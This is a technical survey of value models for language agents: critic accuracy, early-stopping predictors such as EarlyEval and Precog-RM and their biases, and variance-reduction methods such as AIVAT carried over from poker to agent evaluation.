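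Kazemnejad and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the critic's average error growing towards the end of a solution. They suggest that the critic can rely on memory in the early steps because these resemble the training data. The two findings may also differ because they use different measures. If early values are all 0.4 or 0.6 and a critic always gives 0.5, its average error is 0.1 but it explains none of the variance. If late values are all 0 or 1 and the critic gives 0.3 for the 0s and 0.7 for the 1s, its average error is 0.3 but it explains 64% of the variance.

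A critic with low ordering accuracy can still be useful if it gets the important choices right. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a PPO critic in ALFWorld with three continuations per action. The critic ranked 57% of 195 action pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 53% on the half of the pairs where its two estimates were closest, and 71% on the quarter where they were furthest apart. It correctly ranked 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none.

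The agent's success rate was 70.4% when the critic chose among four sampled actions based on the real result of each, compared with 56.9% when the agent took the most common of the four. Only a small part of the gain came from identifying actions that immediately finished the task.

Trained critics may rank actions much less accurately than a few continuations run from the same point. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) tested this in a two-agent system for mathematics problems, using rankings based on 16 new continuations per action as the reference. Rankings from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, while a critic's rankings had a correlation of 0.29. Training the critic on up to four times as much data did not close the gap. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that larger critics were not reliably better when they gave a number immediately, but that critics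 ranked more reliably when they reasoned in text first.

An agent's own preferences are also an unreliable guide to which tool will work best. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared tools that an agent could use next in the same context. At 49% of these decision points, the model ranked a tool above an alternative with a higher measured success rate.

### SCALE's success head and reliability weight

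SCALE's critic has a separate output, or head, for the probability of success, p, which learns from final outcomes with cross-entropy. An action's immediate credit is the change in this probability:

δₜ = pₜ₊₁ − pₜ

At the last step, the real outcome replaces the estimate. The full credit for an action also includes later changes, weighted less by a constant factor at each step. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected credit ranks two actions correctly if their true chances of success differ by more than twice the success head's largest error. In the easy and hard tasks above, the two actions differ by 0.2 and the task-only model is off by 0.1, so the guarantee does not apply because the difference is exactly twice the error.

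Before adding this credit to the usual training signal, SCALE multiplies it by a reliability weight between 0 and 1:

weight = [1 − Brier score / (z̄(1 − z̄))] × explained variance

Here z̄ is the success rate in the current batch of runs, and z̄(1 − z̄) is the Brier score of a model that always predicts that rate. If either factor is negative, SCALE sets it to zero, so a success head that does worse than the constant forecast has no influence.

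The weight depends only on how well the success head predicts outcomes, so it is a weak measure of ordering. In the example, it would be 0.36 × 0.36 ≈ 0.13 for the task-only model and 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 for the perfect one. It is also a single number for the whole batch, whereas *Trust the Critic More* (2026) uses a critic on a problem only if the critic is accurate enough on that problem.

The table shows success rates for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs. ScienceWorld is a text environment for simple science experiments.

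| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.4% | 24.0% | 68.7% |
| Best other method | 94.5% | 64.3% | 79.7% |
| SCALE | 97.4% | 66.5% | 83.8% |

SCALE's largest gain over the best other method was 4.1 points, on WebShop. In separate tests with the larger model Qwen3-8B, removing the reliability weight lowered the average score from 51.8% to 48.0% on the tool-use benchmark BFCL and from 49.1% to 45.8% on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. Removing the success head lowered each score by about nine points. SCALE's critic also had higher explained variance than PPO's on all five benchmarks. The agents' success rates are only indirect evidence that the critic's estimates are accurate.

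### QVal and the values of a stronger agent

Judging a scoring method by the agent it helps to train takes a lot of compute, and the result also depends on the rest of the training setup. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler and colleagues, June 2026) therefore tests the scores directly, by checking whether each method ranks actions in the same order as the action values of a strong reference policy. It compares 21 methods in four environments using six open-weight models, for a total of more than 1,200 evaluations.

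Prompting a language model to score an action consistently beat recent specialized methods, including those based on a model's confidence or on the similarity of text representations. Methods of the same type tended to perform alike. Prompting's advantage held across model sizes and environments, so it makes sense to compare any new value model with a plain prompt first.

The labels in *signalbench-alfworld*, a dataset from what appears to be an earlier version of QVal called *SignalBench*, suggest how the team obtained the reference values. The column names contain "mc_max", which probably means the best result among several Monte Carlo continuations. Many of the values are powers of 0.95. Going to the drawer where a pepper shaker belongs gets 0.9025 (0.95²) if the agent is already holding the shaker, while going to a drawer at the start of a search for a watch gets about 0.158 (0.95³⁶).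 The labels therefore seem to measure how quickly a strong policy could finish the task, not how often it would pass.

Even if the labels were probabilities of success, they would describe the reference policy, not the evaluated agent. Suppose an agent can either rewrite a module or make a small patch. A strong reference policy passes 90% of the time after starting the rewrite and 70% after the patch. The evaluated agent often gets lost in large changes, so it passes 20% of the time after starting the rewrite and 50% after the patch. A value model that correctly preferred the patch for this agent would count as wrong in QVal. A model that matched the reference policy's values exactly would rank the two actions wrongly for this agent and overestimate its chance of success by 70 percentage points after the rewrite and 20 after the patch.

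## Predicting results early and stopping the run

To stop runs early, an evaluator needs a value model that is right when its estimate is close to 0 or 1. Accuracy around 0.5 matters less because those runs continue. Early stopping with the OpenHands critic let every attempt finish and was used only to decide whether to make another. EarlyEval, which Shi and colleagues published in September 2026, stops an attempt partway through and records the predicted result as the score.

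### How EarlyEval decides when to stop

EarlyEval learns from other agents' completed runs on the same benchmark, which public leaderboards often provide. It turns each run of T steps into T + 1 prefixes, starting with the task alone, and labels each prefix with the run's final outcome (a Monte Carlo label).

A program then turns each prefix into as many as 517 numbers. The first 115 describe the agent's behaviour, such as how many edits it has made, how long ago it last ran a test and whether it is repeating itself. Another 320 summarize the words in the task, the agent's actions and the environment's replies. The remaining 82 describe the benchmark's reference solution and how much the agent's work overlaps with it, for example by touching the same files. Only one of the three benchmarks in the study, SWE-bench Verified, publishes such solutions.

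Two classifiers built from decision trees take these numbers as input. One estimates the probability that the run will pass, and the other estimates the probability that it will fail. Their training labels are opposites, so a single classifier with an upper and a lower threshold could in principle do the same job. Scoring a prefix takes less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so checking the run after every step adds little delay.

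The raw scores of such classifiers are often too extreme or too cautious, so EarlyEval calibrates them on training runs that it has set aside:

p = σ(a × logit(raw score) + b)

Here logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)), σ is its inverse, and a and b are the values that best fit the real outcomes. For example, with a = 0.8 and b = 0, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.91. After each step, EarlyEval records a pass if the success probability has reached its threshold, or a failure if the failure probability has reached its own threshold. Otherwise, it lets the agent continue.

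EarlyEval's calibrated scores are still not quite probabilities. It weights each prefix by 1/(T + 1), and this kind of length weighting can bias estimates. The calibration uses the same weights, so it doesn't remove any resulting bias. A threshold of 0.95 is therefore a setting to tune and doesn't guarantee 95% accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, raising the success threshold from 0.95 to 0.97 barely changed the share of correct predictions, which went from 93.9% to 93.5%.

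### Savings and errors on three benchmarks

Shi and colleagues collected 21,678 runs from 16 agents on SWE-bench Verified, 37 on TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and 22 on Toolathlon (tasks that use many different tools). They held out one agent at a time, trained the classifiers on the others and replayed the held-out agent's runs. On TerminalBench, other agents in the training data could share the held-out agent's model or scaffold, so the researchers ran that test twice, once excluding all runs by the same model from the training data and once excluding all runs in the same scaffold.

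The table shows the results at the recommended thresholds. Percentages in brackets are the share of predictions that were correct, and the last column does not distinguish increases from decreases.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Runs stopped as passes | Runs stopped as failures | Average change in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26.0% | 20.4% (93.9%) | 14.4% (96.7%) | 1.1 points |
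| TerminalBench, new model | 0.90 | 25.4% | 1.6% (82.7%) | 19.3% (89.4%) | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new scaffold | 0.85 | 17.7% | 6.2% (69.0%) | 11.2% (91.8%) | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 23.0% | 0% | 27.6% (96.6%) | 0.9 points |

The savings in input text were larger, at 29% to 44%, because the skipped steps come late in the run. Lower thresholds save more but reduce accuracy. At a threshold of 0.75, EarlyEval would skip 63.4% of the steps on SWE-bench Verified and change agents' success rates by an average of 4.1 points. The recommended thresholds are the lowest ones that kept the average change to about two points on these same runs, so the change may be somewhat larger for a new agent.

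EarlyEval predicts failure reliably on all three benchmarks, but it predicts success reliably only on SWE-bench Verified. The reference solutions don't explain much of this difference. Without them, EarlyEval still saved 24.7% of steps on SWE-bench Verified, and 93.9% of all its predictions were correct. One possible reason for the difference is that SWE-bench Verified has many tasks that agents almost always solve, as Shen and colleagues' repeated attempts showed. Success may also be harder to recognize than failure in general, since an agent stuck in a loop rarely recovers, but one that appears to have finished can still fail a hidden test.

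The predicted scores ranked the agents in almost the same order as the real scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the rank correlation was 0.991, and 13 of 16 agents kept their exact rank. In the other tests, which used only the failure classifier, the correlation was between 0.959 and 0.994, and 59% to 70% of agents kept their rank.

### New models and new scaffolds

On TerminalBench, at a threshold of 0.90, EarlyEval saved 25.4% of steps with a new model but only 7.0% with a new scaffold. The failure classifier's confidence fell more than its accuracy. It stopped 19.3% of runs with a new model and 5.1% with a new scaffold, where 93.3% of its stops were correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 raised the savings with a new scaffold to 17.7%, but almost a third of the predicted passes were then wrong.

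Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to how each scaffold shapes the sequence of actions and replies. One scaffold might search, edit and test in a single command where another takes three steps, so the same counts can mean different things. This matters to developers because changing the scaffold is one of the main ways to improve an agent.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, that predictions transfer between models when the scaffold stays the same. They trained a small language model on coding runs by Qwen3.6-27B to predict failure, then applied this monitor to runs by three other models. They set the thresholds to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The monitor caught 30.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures and between 22.7% and 34.7% of the other models' failures. It saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens, compared with 10.0% to 12.0% for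 a rule based only on the number of steps. The monitor needed no retraining for the new models, but the team still needed labelled runs to set the thresholds.

### How stopping changes the measured success rate

A wrongly predicted pass raises the measured success rate, and a wrongly predicted failure lowers it. If the success classifier stops a share c₊ of runs and is right in a fraction q₊ of them, and c₋ and q₋ are the same quantities for the failure classifier, the bias is:

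bias = c₊(1 − q₊) − c₋(1 − q₋)

On SWE-bench Verified at a threshold of 0.95, the success classifier stops 20.4% of runs and is wrong in 6.1% of them, which raises the measured pass rate by 1.2 points (0.204 × 0.061). The failure classifier stops 14.4% and is wrong in 3.3% of them, which lowers the rate by 0.5 points. The net bias is about +0.8 points, the same as the average change that Shi and colleagues report. Across all 500 tasks, about six failures count as passes and two or three passes count as failures.

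The bias differs between agents. EarlyEval underestimated the three best agents on SWE-bench Verified, by 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.4 for GPT-5.2 and 0.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Gemini 3 Pro were two points ahead of an agent with the average bias of +0.8, it would appear 0.2 points behind. Repeating the evaluation would not correct this, because the classifiers would tend to make the same mistakes.

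Such errors are to be expected when a new agent differs from those in the training data. A strong agent may recover from situations in which the older agents usually failed, so the failure classifier will stop some runs that would have passed. An agent with a new weakness may fail where the older agents usually succeeded, so the success classifier will count some runs as passes that would have failed. Both errors make the new agent's results look more like the older agents' results than they really are.

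Using only the failure classifier can bias a score downward but never upward, though the size of the bias varies. On TerminalBench, with new models and a threshold of 0.90, it lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.2 points in the Claude Code scaffold, 3.6 in Terminus-2 and 4.6 in OpenHands. Comparisons between scaffolds for that model could therefore be off by up to 3.4 points.

Even if a monitor stops the same fraction of every agent's successful runs, it lowers the success rates of stronger agents more. If it stops 5% of them, an agent with a success rate of 80% loses four percentage points and one with 40% loses two. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *StopLoss* that the fraction also varies in practice. Their monitor reads an agent's last three actions and the replies to them at step 5 and every third step after that. They used 90 successful runs by GPT models on a separate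 set of coding tasks to choose a threshold meant to stop at most 5% of successful runs. For GPT-5.6 Luna, this threshold stopped 1.0% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% on a subset of the harder SWE-Bench Pro.

The monitor ranked failures above successes about equally well on both benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.62 on the first and 0.61 on the second. A good ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that a threshold will carry over. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs contribute to the problem, because each check is another chance to cross the threshold. But the median successful run had only one more check on SWE-Bench Pro (four in 16 steps) than on SWE-bench Verified (three in 13 steps), so successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro probably also received higher failure scores at each check.

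Their aim was to save money on real work, but the numbers show what could happen if an evaluator counted the stopped runs as failures:

| Model on SWE-Bench Pro (213 tasks) | Real success rate | Successful runs stopped | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 67.6% | 27.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.2% | 8.4% | 46.0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's lead would shrink from 17 points to less than 3, even though each model's threshold was set using successful runs from its own family.

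A larger language model can make better predictions but may cost more than it saves. Claude Opus 5 had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.75, when it judged Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on SWE-bench Verified. Stopping runs based on its predictions avoided 16.0% of the cost of running the agent, but the checks added 44.9%.

An evaluator can estimate the bias by letting a random sample of runs finish, though this reduces the savings. Shi and colleagues still want final published scores to come from complete runs, because early stopping shifts success rates by one or two points. The method also requires existing labelled runs, so it cannot be used for the first evaluation on a new benchmark.

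### Hard tasks and failing runs

Like the task-only model in the previous section, a real predictor can look accurate just by recognizing which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) gives an example with two Django tasks. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that scores every attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs but only 0.5 within either task.

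A test of EarlyEval's features used 67,074 coding runs by a different agent and kept the test tasks out of training. Before the agent had done anything, the AUROC across all runs was already 0.72. Among attempts at the same task, it was 0.5 at that point, as it must be when all attempts look the same. It stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 over the next five steps and was still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

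Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found much the same in 147,002 coding runs from four combinations of model and scaffold. When they compared attempts at the same task after the first 20,000 tokens, simple statistical models and a fine-tuned language model all had AUROCs of about 0.50, as did models trained on one combination and tested on another. By 20,000 tokens, 88% of agents in the largest set of runs had run a test and 33% had edited code. In that set, the AUROC rose to 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, by which time only 23% of the runs were still going.

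These results give little reason to stop one attempt at a task and continue another. The estimates could still be accurate, because early in a run every attempt may have nearly the same true value, and then even a perfect value model could not predict which attempts will pass.

Knowing which tasks are hard helps an evaluator predict the score of an agent that resembles earlier ones, but not see how a new agent differs from them. Suppose earlier agents passed 95% of the time on a group of easy tasks, and a change to the prompt lowers this to 80%. If the predictor stops all of these runs early and records them as passes because the tasks are easy, both versions score 100% and the evaluator misses the drop.

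EarlyEval relies on the agent's behaviour as well as the task. Without the behavioural features, it saved 16.4% of steps on SWE-bench Verified instead of 26.0%. However, behaviour such as run length also reflects the task's difficulty. Shi and colleagues trained the classifiers on other agents' attempts at the same tasks they tested on, so we can't tell from their results how much the predictions depended on information about the task and how much on behaviour in the run.

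The problem may grow as agents improve. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that predictors were worse at telling good attempts from bad ones for more capable models. The AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Some published figures are also too high because they use predictions made after a fixed fraction of the run, such as the first quarter. That point is known only once the run has ended, and its position reveals the run's total length. Correcting this lowered one published predictor's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.57.

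Weak predictions also limit how much compute a team can save by abandoning a run and restarting. Srinivasan and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate restarting with a fixed token budget per task. In 216 of 224 settings, letting the original run continue solved at least as many tasks as restarting, used no more tokens, and was strictly better on one of these two measures.

### Precog-RM and labelled runs of the same task

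*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes Precog-RM, which compares each run only with other runs of the same task to avoid confusing hard tasks with bad runs. A ready-made text encoder converts every action and every reply from the environment into a vector. A small neural network then condenses the whole sequence into 128 numbers, which give the run's position in a space shared by all runs. The network is trained to place runs of the same task close together if they had the same outcome and further apart if they did not.

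For a new task, Precog-RM needs a few labelled runs, including at least one success and one failure. It averages the positions of the successes to get a success prototype and does the same for the failures. A new run's probability of success depends on its distance to each:

P(success) = exp(−d_success) / [exp(−d_success) + exp(−d_failure)]

A run at a distance of 1 from the success prototype and 2 from the failure prototype gets a success probability of 0.73. Nothing has to be retrained for the new task.

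Gill and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks (Tau2-Bench), tool use (BFCL) and simulated medical consultations (AgentClinic), with three models making 50 attempts at each task. The table gives the average within-task AUROC on tasks that were not in the training data. In the last two columns, Precog-RM again had four labelled runs of each kind.

| Benchmark | One success and one failure | Four of each | Network trained only on the other two benchmarks | Untrained network |
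|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| BFCL | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| AgentClinic | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

Precog-RM transferred well to new models. When it was trained on runs from two models and tested on runs from the third, its average AUROC was 0.84, compared with about 0.86 when the tested model was also in the training data. It didn't transfer to new benchmarks, where it performed worse after training on other benchmarks than with no training.

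These figures are much higher than the within-task results for coding agents, but Precog-RM scored complete runs, which is easier than predicting their results early. The AgentClinic runs were complete except for the last step, which the team removed because it contains the diagnosis that the grader checks.

A second version makes predictions during the run. With a threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of runs on Tau2-Bench, which saved 20% of the steps, and it correctly predicted the results of 84% of the runs it stopped. On BFCL it stopped 37% of runs, saved 16% of the steps and was correct for 90% of the stopped runs. Its errors on Tau2-Bench amount to about 7% of all runs, compared with 1.7% for EarlyEval on SWE-bench Verified. On AgentClinic its predictions were close to chance.

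Results on AgentClinic are hard to predict partly because luck affects them until the final step. Gill and colleagues took runs that had reached that step and had the same model repeat its diagnosis ten times. Depending on the model, the repeated diagnoses were a real mix of right and wrong in 17% to 34% of the runs. Even a predictor that gave the exact chance of success just before the diagnosis would have an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95 for these models.

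The main application is training agents. The team trained the small model Qwen3-8B on Tau2-Bench's retail tasks using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which makes several attempts at each task and reinforces the better ones. Precog-RM stopped attempts once its confidence was high enough and supplied its prediction as the reward. The table shows results for three of the settings, averaged over three training runs.

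| Training method | Training compute saved | Success rate on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 20.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0% | 35.0% |
| Precog-RM, cautious setting | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Precog-RM, threshold 0.8 | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Precog-RM, threshold 0.7 | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The success rate of ordinary GRPO varied by 3.6 points between training runs, so the 3.1-point drop at a compute saving of 47.3% could be chance. However, three training runs are too few to rule out a real drop. At that setting, Precog-RM started with labelled runs that another model had generated earlier, and the 47.3% figure leaves out the compute used to generate them.

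To test Precog-RM's accuracy, Gill and colleagues first made ten attempts at each task and dropped the task if all ten passed or all ten failed. The training experiment did not exclude such tasks. They argue that predictions matter only on tasks with mixed outcomes, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts with equal rewards, but an evaluator has to score every task. In Shen and colleagues' study, most coding tasks had the same outcome in all eight attempts, so an evaluator could not have used those runs to form both prototypes for these tasks. Even when outcomes are mixed, it takes at least eight complete runs to get four labelled successes and four labelled failures, while many evaluations run each agent only once per task. The method is therefore more practical when labelled runs from earlier agents already exist, or when a team plans to run the same tasks many times.

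## Using value estimates to reduce noise in direct evaluation

An evaluator who runs every episode to the end can still use a value model to reduce the effect of luck on the results. The real outcomes stay in the calculation, so errors in the model make the correction less effective but don't bias the measured success rate. This is true even of a model trained on a different agent's runs, provided the evaluator finalizes the model before seeing the results.

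### Subtracting something whose average is zero

Let z be a run's outcome and C some other quantity, measured on the same run, whose average is known to be exactly zero. The evaluator replaces z with z − λC, where λ is a fixed number. The average stays the same for any λ, but the variance becomes:

Var(z − λC) = Var(z) − 2λ Cov(z, C) + λ² Var(C)

This is smallest at λ = Cov(z, C)/Var(C), which leaves:

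(1 − ρ²) × Var(z)

where ρ is the correlation between z and C. Statisticians call C a control variate. At a correlation of 0.8, 36% of the variance remains, so the evaluator needs about 2.8 times fewer runs, or 288 instead of 800. At a correlation of 0.3, 91% remains and the saving is small. As *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) shows, any λ between zero and twice the best value reduces the variance, while a λ outside that range increases it.

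The simplest use of value estimates is to correct for an easy or hard draw of tasks. Suppose an evaluator draws 200 tasks from a pool of 5,000. A value model can score the starting prefix of every task in the pool without running the agent. If its estimates average 0.42 over the pool and 0.46 over the 200 drawn tasks, the drawn tasks look four percentage points easier than the pool. With λ = 1, the evaluator subtracts 0.04 from the measured success rate.

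In Bjarnason and colleagues' results for DeepSWE-preview, the choice of tasks accounted for about half the variance (the error was 2.1 points with task choice included and 1.5 without it). Even a perfect forecast of each task's success rate would therefore correlate with the outcomes at only about 0.7, and would halve the number of runs needed.

This correction does nothing if the evaluator runs every task in a fixed benchmark, because the average estimate over the tasks run then equals the average over the whole pool. If the pool is unavailable, the evaluator can take the average from older data, as *HERO* (2026) does with a historical dataset much larger than the current evaluation. The old and new tasks must be of the same kind, or the correction will introduce bias.

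### Removing luck along the way

Luck during the run can be treated in a similar way. At each random event with known probabilities, the evaluator compares the value of what happened with the average value of what could have happened:

corrected score = z − Σ [ V(what happened) − average V(what could have happened) ]

The sum runs over all such events in the episode. Before each event, the bracket's expected value is zero for any function V, because the second term is the average of the first.

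Suppose a fair coin flip gives an agent a fast server on heads and a slow one on tails. The agent passes 80% of the time with the fast server and 20% with the slow one, so its true success rate is 50%. The value model underestimates this difference, predicting 0.7 after heads and 0.3 after tails. The average of the two predictions is 0.5, so heads counts as 0.2 of good luck and tails as 0.2 of bad luck.

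| Flip and result | How often | Outcome | Luck | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, pass | 40% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Heads, fail | 10% | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tails, pass | 10% | 1 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Tails, fail | 40% | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The corrected scores still average 0.5, but their variance falls from 0.25 to 0.17, which cuts the number of runs needed by about a third. Using the true values, 0.8 and 0.2, would have lowered the variance only slightly more, to 0.16. A model that swapped the estimates for the two servers, giving 0.3 after heads and 0.7 after tails, would raise the variance to 0.41 without changing the average. Individual corrected scores, such as 1.2 or −0.2, are meaningful only when averaged.

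The remaining variance comes from what happens after the flip. If the evaluator could correct every random event using the true values, the bracketed terms would add up to the outcome minus the starting value. Every run would get the same corrected score, the true success rate, so a single run would be enough.

### MIVAT and AIVAT in poker

Researchers developed these corrections mainly for poker, where luck can hide large differences in skill. In a 2015 match of 80,000 hands, the program Claudico lost to professionals by a margin that players consider huge, yet the result was only borderline statistically significant.

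*Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) introduced MIVAT, which corrects poker scores for the luck of the deal, whose probabilities are known exactly. Earlier work had relied on a value function that experts designed for one form of the game. White and Bowling instead learned the function from past hands, choosing the weights that gave the corrected scores the lowest variance. They trained it on 450,000 hands and tested it on 50,000 others. In two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, MIVAT reduced the standard deviation of a player's result by 58%, about as much as the expert design did. The reduction was 23% in two-player no-limit poker, where players choose their bet sizes, and 18% in a six-player game.

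MIVAT doesn't correct for the luck in a player's own choices. A good poker player bluffs at random, and may happen to bluff at a good or a bad moment. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) adds corrections for the actions of any player whose probabilities are known, usually the program being evaluated. It also averages over the private cards that this player could have held, because the opponent can't see those cards and would have acted the same way whichever they were.

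The proof that AIVAT is unbiased uses the same reasoning as the coin flip. Each correction is the average value before a choice minus the value after it. The average of the second term, weighted by the probability of each choice, equals the first term, so the correction averages to zero. The opponent's probabilities are unknown, but they are the same for all the hands that AIVAT averages over, so they cancel.

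Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands of no-limit poker that a program played against itself. "Imaginary hands" refers to the averaging over private cards.

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Reduction in hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings only | 26.0 | – |
| MIVAT | 21.3 | 1.5 times |
| MIVAT with imaginary hands | 16.1 | 2.6 times |
| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10 times |

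The value function for these tests came from a heavily simplified version of the game in which most card situations were indistinguishable. In a much smaller game, where the values were almost exact, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation. When one player followed a very different strategy from the one the values were based on, the reduction was 75%. Correcting that player's actions as well lowered the reduction to 69%, so extra corrections based on poor values can add noise.

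The poker program DeepStack played 44,852 games against 33 professionals in 2016. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) gives its winnings as 492 ± 220 thousandths of a big blind per game (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). With AIVAT, the estimate was 486 ± 40. Without it, narrowing the interval that much would have taken about 30 times as many games. *DeepStack* (2017) attributes the large reduction in noise to the program's own value estimates, which suited AIVAT well. AIVAT also made it possible to show that DeepStack had beaten 10 of the 11 professionals who finished their 3,000 games.

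Correcting Pluribus's results with AIVAT changed a loss into a win. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which developed the program with Facebook, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. Measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand, it lost 70 with a standard error of 88 before the correction, and won 48 with a standard error of 25 after it. The two figures are compatible because the raw loss was less than one standard error from zero, but only the corrected figure is strong enough to support a conclusion.

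Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of scoring to language models in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. They had each model play 5,000 hands of poker against a strong program and corrected the results with AIVAT. Testing GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost $1,915. They estimate that AIVAT gives a tenfold saving, so the same precision without it would have cost about $19,000. GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 ± 3.7 big blinds per hundred hands and GPT-5.3 lost 16 ± 3, so even the corrected scores are too noisy to show which model is better.

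Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, found a larger reduction in variance in 71,439 hands played by 15 language-model agents, with a median of 54-fold and a range of 24 to 86. They also address when to stop collecting results. In a simulation where the true average was zero, an evaluator who checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand and stopped as soon as it excluded zero found a false effect 61% of the time. Li, Chen and Huang instead use wider intervals that allow for repeated checking, but these are only approximately valid. When they resampled the corrected hands, the false-positive rate was about 12% instead of the intended 5%.

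### Value functions fitted to the evaluation data

The proofs allow any value function, but they assume that it doesn't depend on the luck it is supposed to correct for. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, May 2026) shows what can happen when this assumption fails.

One study let the value of every situation in the 10,000 Pluribus hands vary freely, and adjusted these values to minimize the variance of the corrected scores on those same hands. White and Bowling had used the same objective, but on separate training hands. Every player then appeared to win more than 2 big blinds per hand, with standard errors between 0.025 and 0.113. Players regard a win rate of 0.1 big blinds per hand as immense, and they can't all win, because the chips one player wins come from the others.

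In a second experiment, Kim and Sandholm adjusted the values to make a given player's result look like the most significant win or loss possible. For each of the 14 players, including Pluribus, they got a significant win with one value function and a significant loss with another on the same hands. All the p-values were below 10⁻⁶³.

The coin flip shows why this works. If heads comes up in six of ten runs, the average correction is a tenth of the gap between V(heads) and V(tails). An evaluator who has seen the flips can set the gap to 1 and lower the measured success rate by ten points, or set it to −1 and raise the rate by ten. If the values were fixed in advance, an excess of heads would be as likely as an excess of tails, so the effect would average out over repeated evaluations. In poker, the evaluator can adjust the values of thousands of situations, which leaves much more room for manipulation.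 An overfitted model can distort the result in the same way even if the evaluator doesn't intend to cheat.

Kim and Sandholm's rule is to fix the value function before seeing the evaluation data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they say the Pluribus result was correct. The same caution applies to choosing λ and choosing among value models, because an evaluator who tries ten models and reports the most favourable result has fitted the correction to the data.

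The rule allows learning during an evaluation. Li, Chen and Huang prove that a value function may be updated after every hand if the correction for each hand uses a function updated only on earlier hands. In a small poker game where the initial function assumed the wrong opponent, these updates recovered 77% to 79% of the variance reduction that the initial function had missed. Evaluators can also split the runs into groups and correct each group with a model trained on the others.

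Kim and Sandholm also propose a way to save more runs, at the risk of some bias. Their value model outputs an uncertainty for each estimate, and hands with uncertain corrections count less towards the average. This weighting gave a standard error of 75, compared with 88 for the plain winnings, which is equivalent to needing about 27% fewer hands. The saving is 43% compared with weighting the corrected scores equally, but those equally weighted scores were noisier than the plain winnings, with a standard error of 99.

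The bias arises if the weights are related to the results. Kim and Sandholm estimate it at 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand, far less than the 24 thousandths by which the standard error fell. It could be larger for language agents. If a value model is least certain about long tasks and the agent usually fails them, giving those tasks less weight will make the agent look better than it is.

### What carries over to language agents

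Anyone with access to a language agent's model can compute the probabilities of the agent's own choices. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to correct estimates about single texts, where the only randomness is in the choice of tokens. At each token, the method replaces the value of the sampled token with the average over all the tokens the model could have sampled. The resulting estimate is unbiased for any fixed value function and has no variance if the function is exactly right.

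The gains were smaller than in poker for the two tasks most like pass/fail evaluation. The median variance reduction was 36% for estimating how often software would detect a hidden watermark in a model's text, and 12% for estimating the probability of rare events using a value function learned from samples.

Doing this for an agent would require a value for every possible next token at every point in a long run. A cheaper way is to approximate the average by sampling, as *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) does with other signals that models generate. At each step, the evaluator asks the agent for a few more actions from the same prefix, without executing them, and subtracts:

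Q(s, action taken) − average Q(s, extra actions)

All the actions come from the same policy, so the difference averages to zero. The evaluator doesn't need the probabilities, so the method works with commercial models that don't provide them.

The correction may not reduce variance enough to justify the extra model calls. In the Django example, the outcome has a variance of 0.24, and the choice between a broad and a narrow search accounts for only 0.03 of it. With perfect action values and four extra samples, the correction would lower the variance by about 9%. Taking four extra samples at every step would require five times as many model calls, so the total variance would have to fall by 80% to justify them. That is unlikely with current critics, which often rank actions little better than chance. The method makes more sense when model calls are a small share of a run's cost, for example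 when people have to grade the results.

Randomness in the environment is harder to correct for because nobody knows the probability that a website will time out or that a user will change their mind, and guessing it can bias the result. If heads in the coin example comes up 60% of the time but the evaluator assumes 50%, the true success rate is 0.56 but the corrected scores average 0.52. More runs won't fix this error.

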